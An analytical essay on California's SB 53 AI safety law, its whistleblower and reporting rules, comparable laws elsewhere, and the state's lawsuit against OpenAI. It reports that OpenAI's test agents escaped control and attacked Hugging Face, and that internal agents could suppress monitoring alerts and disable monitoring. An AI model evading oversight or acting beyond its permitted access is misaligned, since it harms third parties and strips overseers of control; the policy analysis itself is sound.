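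A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused harm on that scale. It might fit the fourth kind of incident better, but that kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's cybersecurity test was such an evaluation.

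*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI opposed the law before its models attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

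### Protection for employees

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard would make an unexplained dismissal hard to defend.

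Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the investigation. Directors and officers receive the reports at least quarterly, except anyone a report accuses. Such a channel could have brought the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring to people other than the executives who dismissed them, if the warnings met the law's conditions.

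SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer in another job who sees a breach has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

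It also covers only reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Reports to journalists and outside evaluators are not covered. A safety researcher who takes a concern to METR therefore gets no protection from this part of the law, even if the company has invited METR to investigate. OpenAI's remaining staff would be safer reporting to the Attorney General's office.

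### Laws elsewhere, and one voluntary accord

A law can require a company to publish documents or to provide evidence of its conduct, such as an audit of what staff did. SB 53 mainly requires documents. The legislature removed independent safety audits from the bill, according to Jenner & Block. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

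The table compares SB 53 with the other main measures. Its entries for SB 813 and AB 1405 describe the two California bills as introduced in 2025.

| Measure | Date in force | What it asks for | Conduct or documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A framework that the company must follow, summaries of tests, incident reports | Mostly documents; the duty to comply concerns conduct, but nobody routinely checks it |
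| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports | Mostly documents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Adds audits to written duties | Conduct, if auditors can see internal records |
| California's SB 813 | Binding only if enacted | State-approved private bodies that could certify AI developers | Conduct, but only for developers that seek certification |
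| California's AB 1405 | Binding only if enacted; planned start in 2027 | AI auditors enrol with the state | Neither: it regulates auditors |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports; frameworks and model reports for the EU's AI Office | Both: the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself |

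New York's law is similar to California's SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The Illinois audits could fill the largest gap in SB 53 by having auditors check whether a company followed its framework, depending on what they are allowed to see. The first audits aren't due until 2028.

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which is one way to show compliance. The Commission can ask for access to investigate a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, evaluating a model would not show whether the company had followed its own framework.

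Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee under the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An outside auditor could produce better evidence of conduct than SB 53 does if the companies give the auditor access and publish the results.

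Congress could replace some of these state rules, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Some legislators have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill, but it had not passed by mid-November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

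### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people.

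The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about its testing were misleading and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number comes from the company's reports, and IBTimes UK cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

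OpenAI has already conceded part of the factual case by acknowledging that its monitoring did not cover every run. It may be harder for the state to show that the company's assurances were misleading when it made them. The two employees' emails could matter here, because they suggest that executives knew about the weakness months before the attack.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes another allegation that does not depend on that attack. The state notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents deceived OpenAI and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, their behavior could be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it as one, because such reports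 are confidential.

OpenAI replies that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned activity. It also complains that the state has singled it out, which may be fair. But other laboratories having the same problem does not show that OpenAI's own assurances were accurate, and it might even help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

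The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated. The state served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

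Both accounts could be true, because a company can give several briefings and still withhold the documents an investigator wants. OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect details of security flaws. But in September it had promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", so refusing to list them for a regulator would be hard to reconcile with its own policy. The state says that seven weeks after the subpoena, it still did not have the records it had asked for.

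### Does the complaint rely on SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on nuisance. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations cite SB 53. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But it requests civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which are not the penalties set by SB 53.

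The state may have preferred the older laws because SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its framework, and the state wants a judge to order changes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that these changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies could cost much more than the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties between them, although counting each misleading statement or affected customer could produce a far larger sum.

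Under the older laws, the state also does not need to argue about what OpenAI's framework required during a test. It can compare OpenAI's practice with anything the company told the public, including promises outside its framework. If the state wins this way, companies will have reason to be careful about every safety claim they make. But the court may not have decided whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework.

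The case was still at an early stage in late November, and no court is known to have ruled on Bonta's accusations. He repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The lawsuit may be most useful to outsiders for the evidence it produces. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that material private. Other investigations might also make records public. The Federal Trade Commission is examining the whole industry, and 15 states have jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's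 Office.

### When legal pressure works

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, studies how the law affects voluntary promises. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when a commitment to self-policing led to better compliance. Some of these facilities had made that commitment under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

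Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can use a company's willingness to behave well but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

SB 53 mostly lacks close surveillance. California can fine a company for ignoring its framework but has no inspectors to find out whether it did. By this evidence, the Illinois audits and the Commission's power to evaluate models should do more than a larger fine to make companies keep their promises. The finding about past compliance is also a reason not to rely on self-regulation to reform the companies with the worst records.

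The comparison has limits. The study was observational, so facilities that volunteered may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture. Environmental inspectors also had established legal standards to apply, while AI regulators are still working out what to check.

### Do companies promise less when the law can enforce it?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise replacing "will" with "may", which could weaken the frameworks the law was meant to enforce.

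The timing of Anthropic's version 3.0 fits this objection. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its general pledge to pause. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and a fine of up to $1 million is far less than the cost of a long pause, so legal risk was probably not the main reason. Version 3.0 also added regular Risk Reports, which create new promises that California could enforce.

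Companies had also been loosening their promises before the law existed. OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May. The governor signed SB 53 that September.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is better evidence for the objection, because OpenAI wrote it partly to meet SB 53 and left out the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, California may be unable to fine OpenAI just for ignoring that instruction. But OpenAI presents the newer document as an application of the older one, so a court might decide that both count. The newer document is also broader in other respects.

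Legal caution might also explain why OpenAI has not yet put its safety cases and stage reviews into its framework, where California could enforce them. But OpenAI may just not have finished rewriting the framework.

The evidence so far suggests that companies keep some of their strictest promises out of the documents they write for regulators, but it does not show that SB 53 caused them to weaken their policies. OpenAI's next version of the Preparedness Framework will be a better test. If California treats that document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company will have 30 days to publish a justification for any material change, including removing the instruction to halt. A materially misleading justification could break the law.
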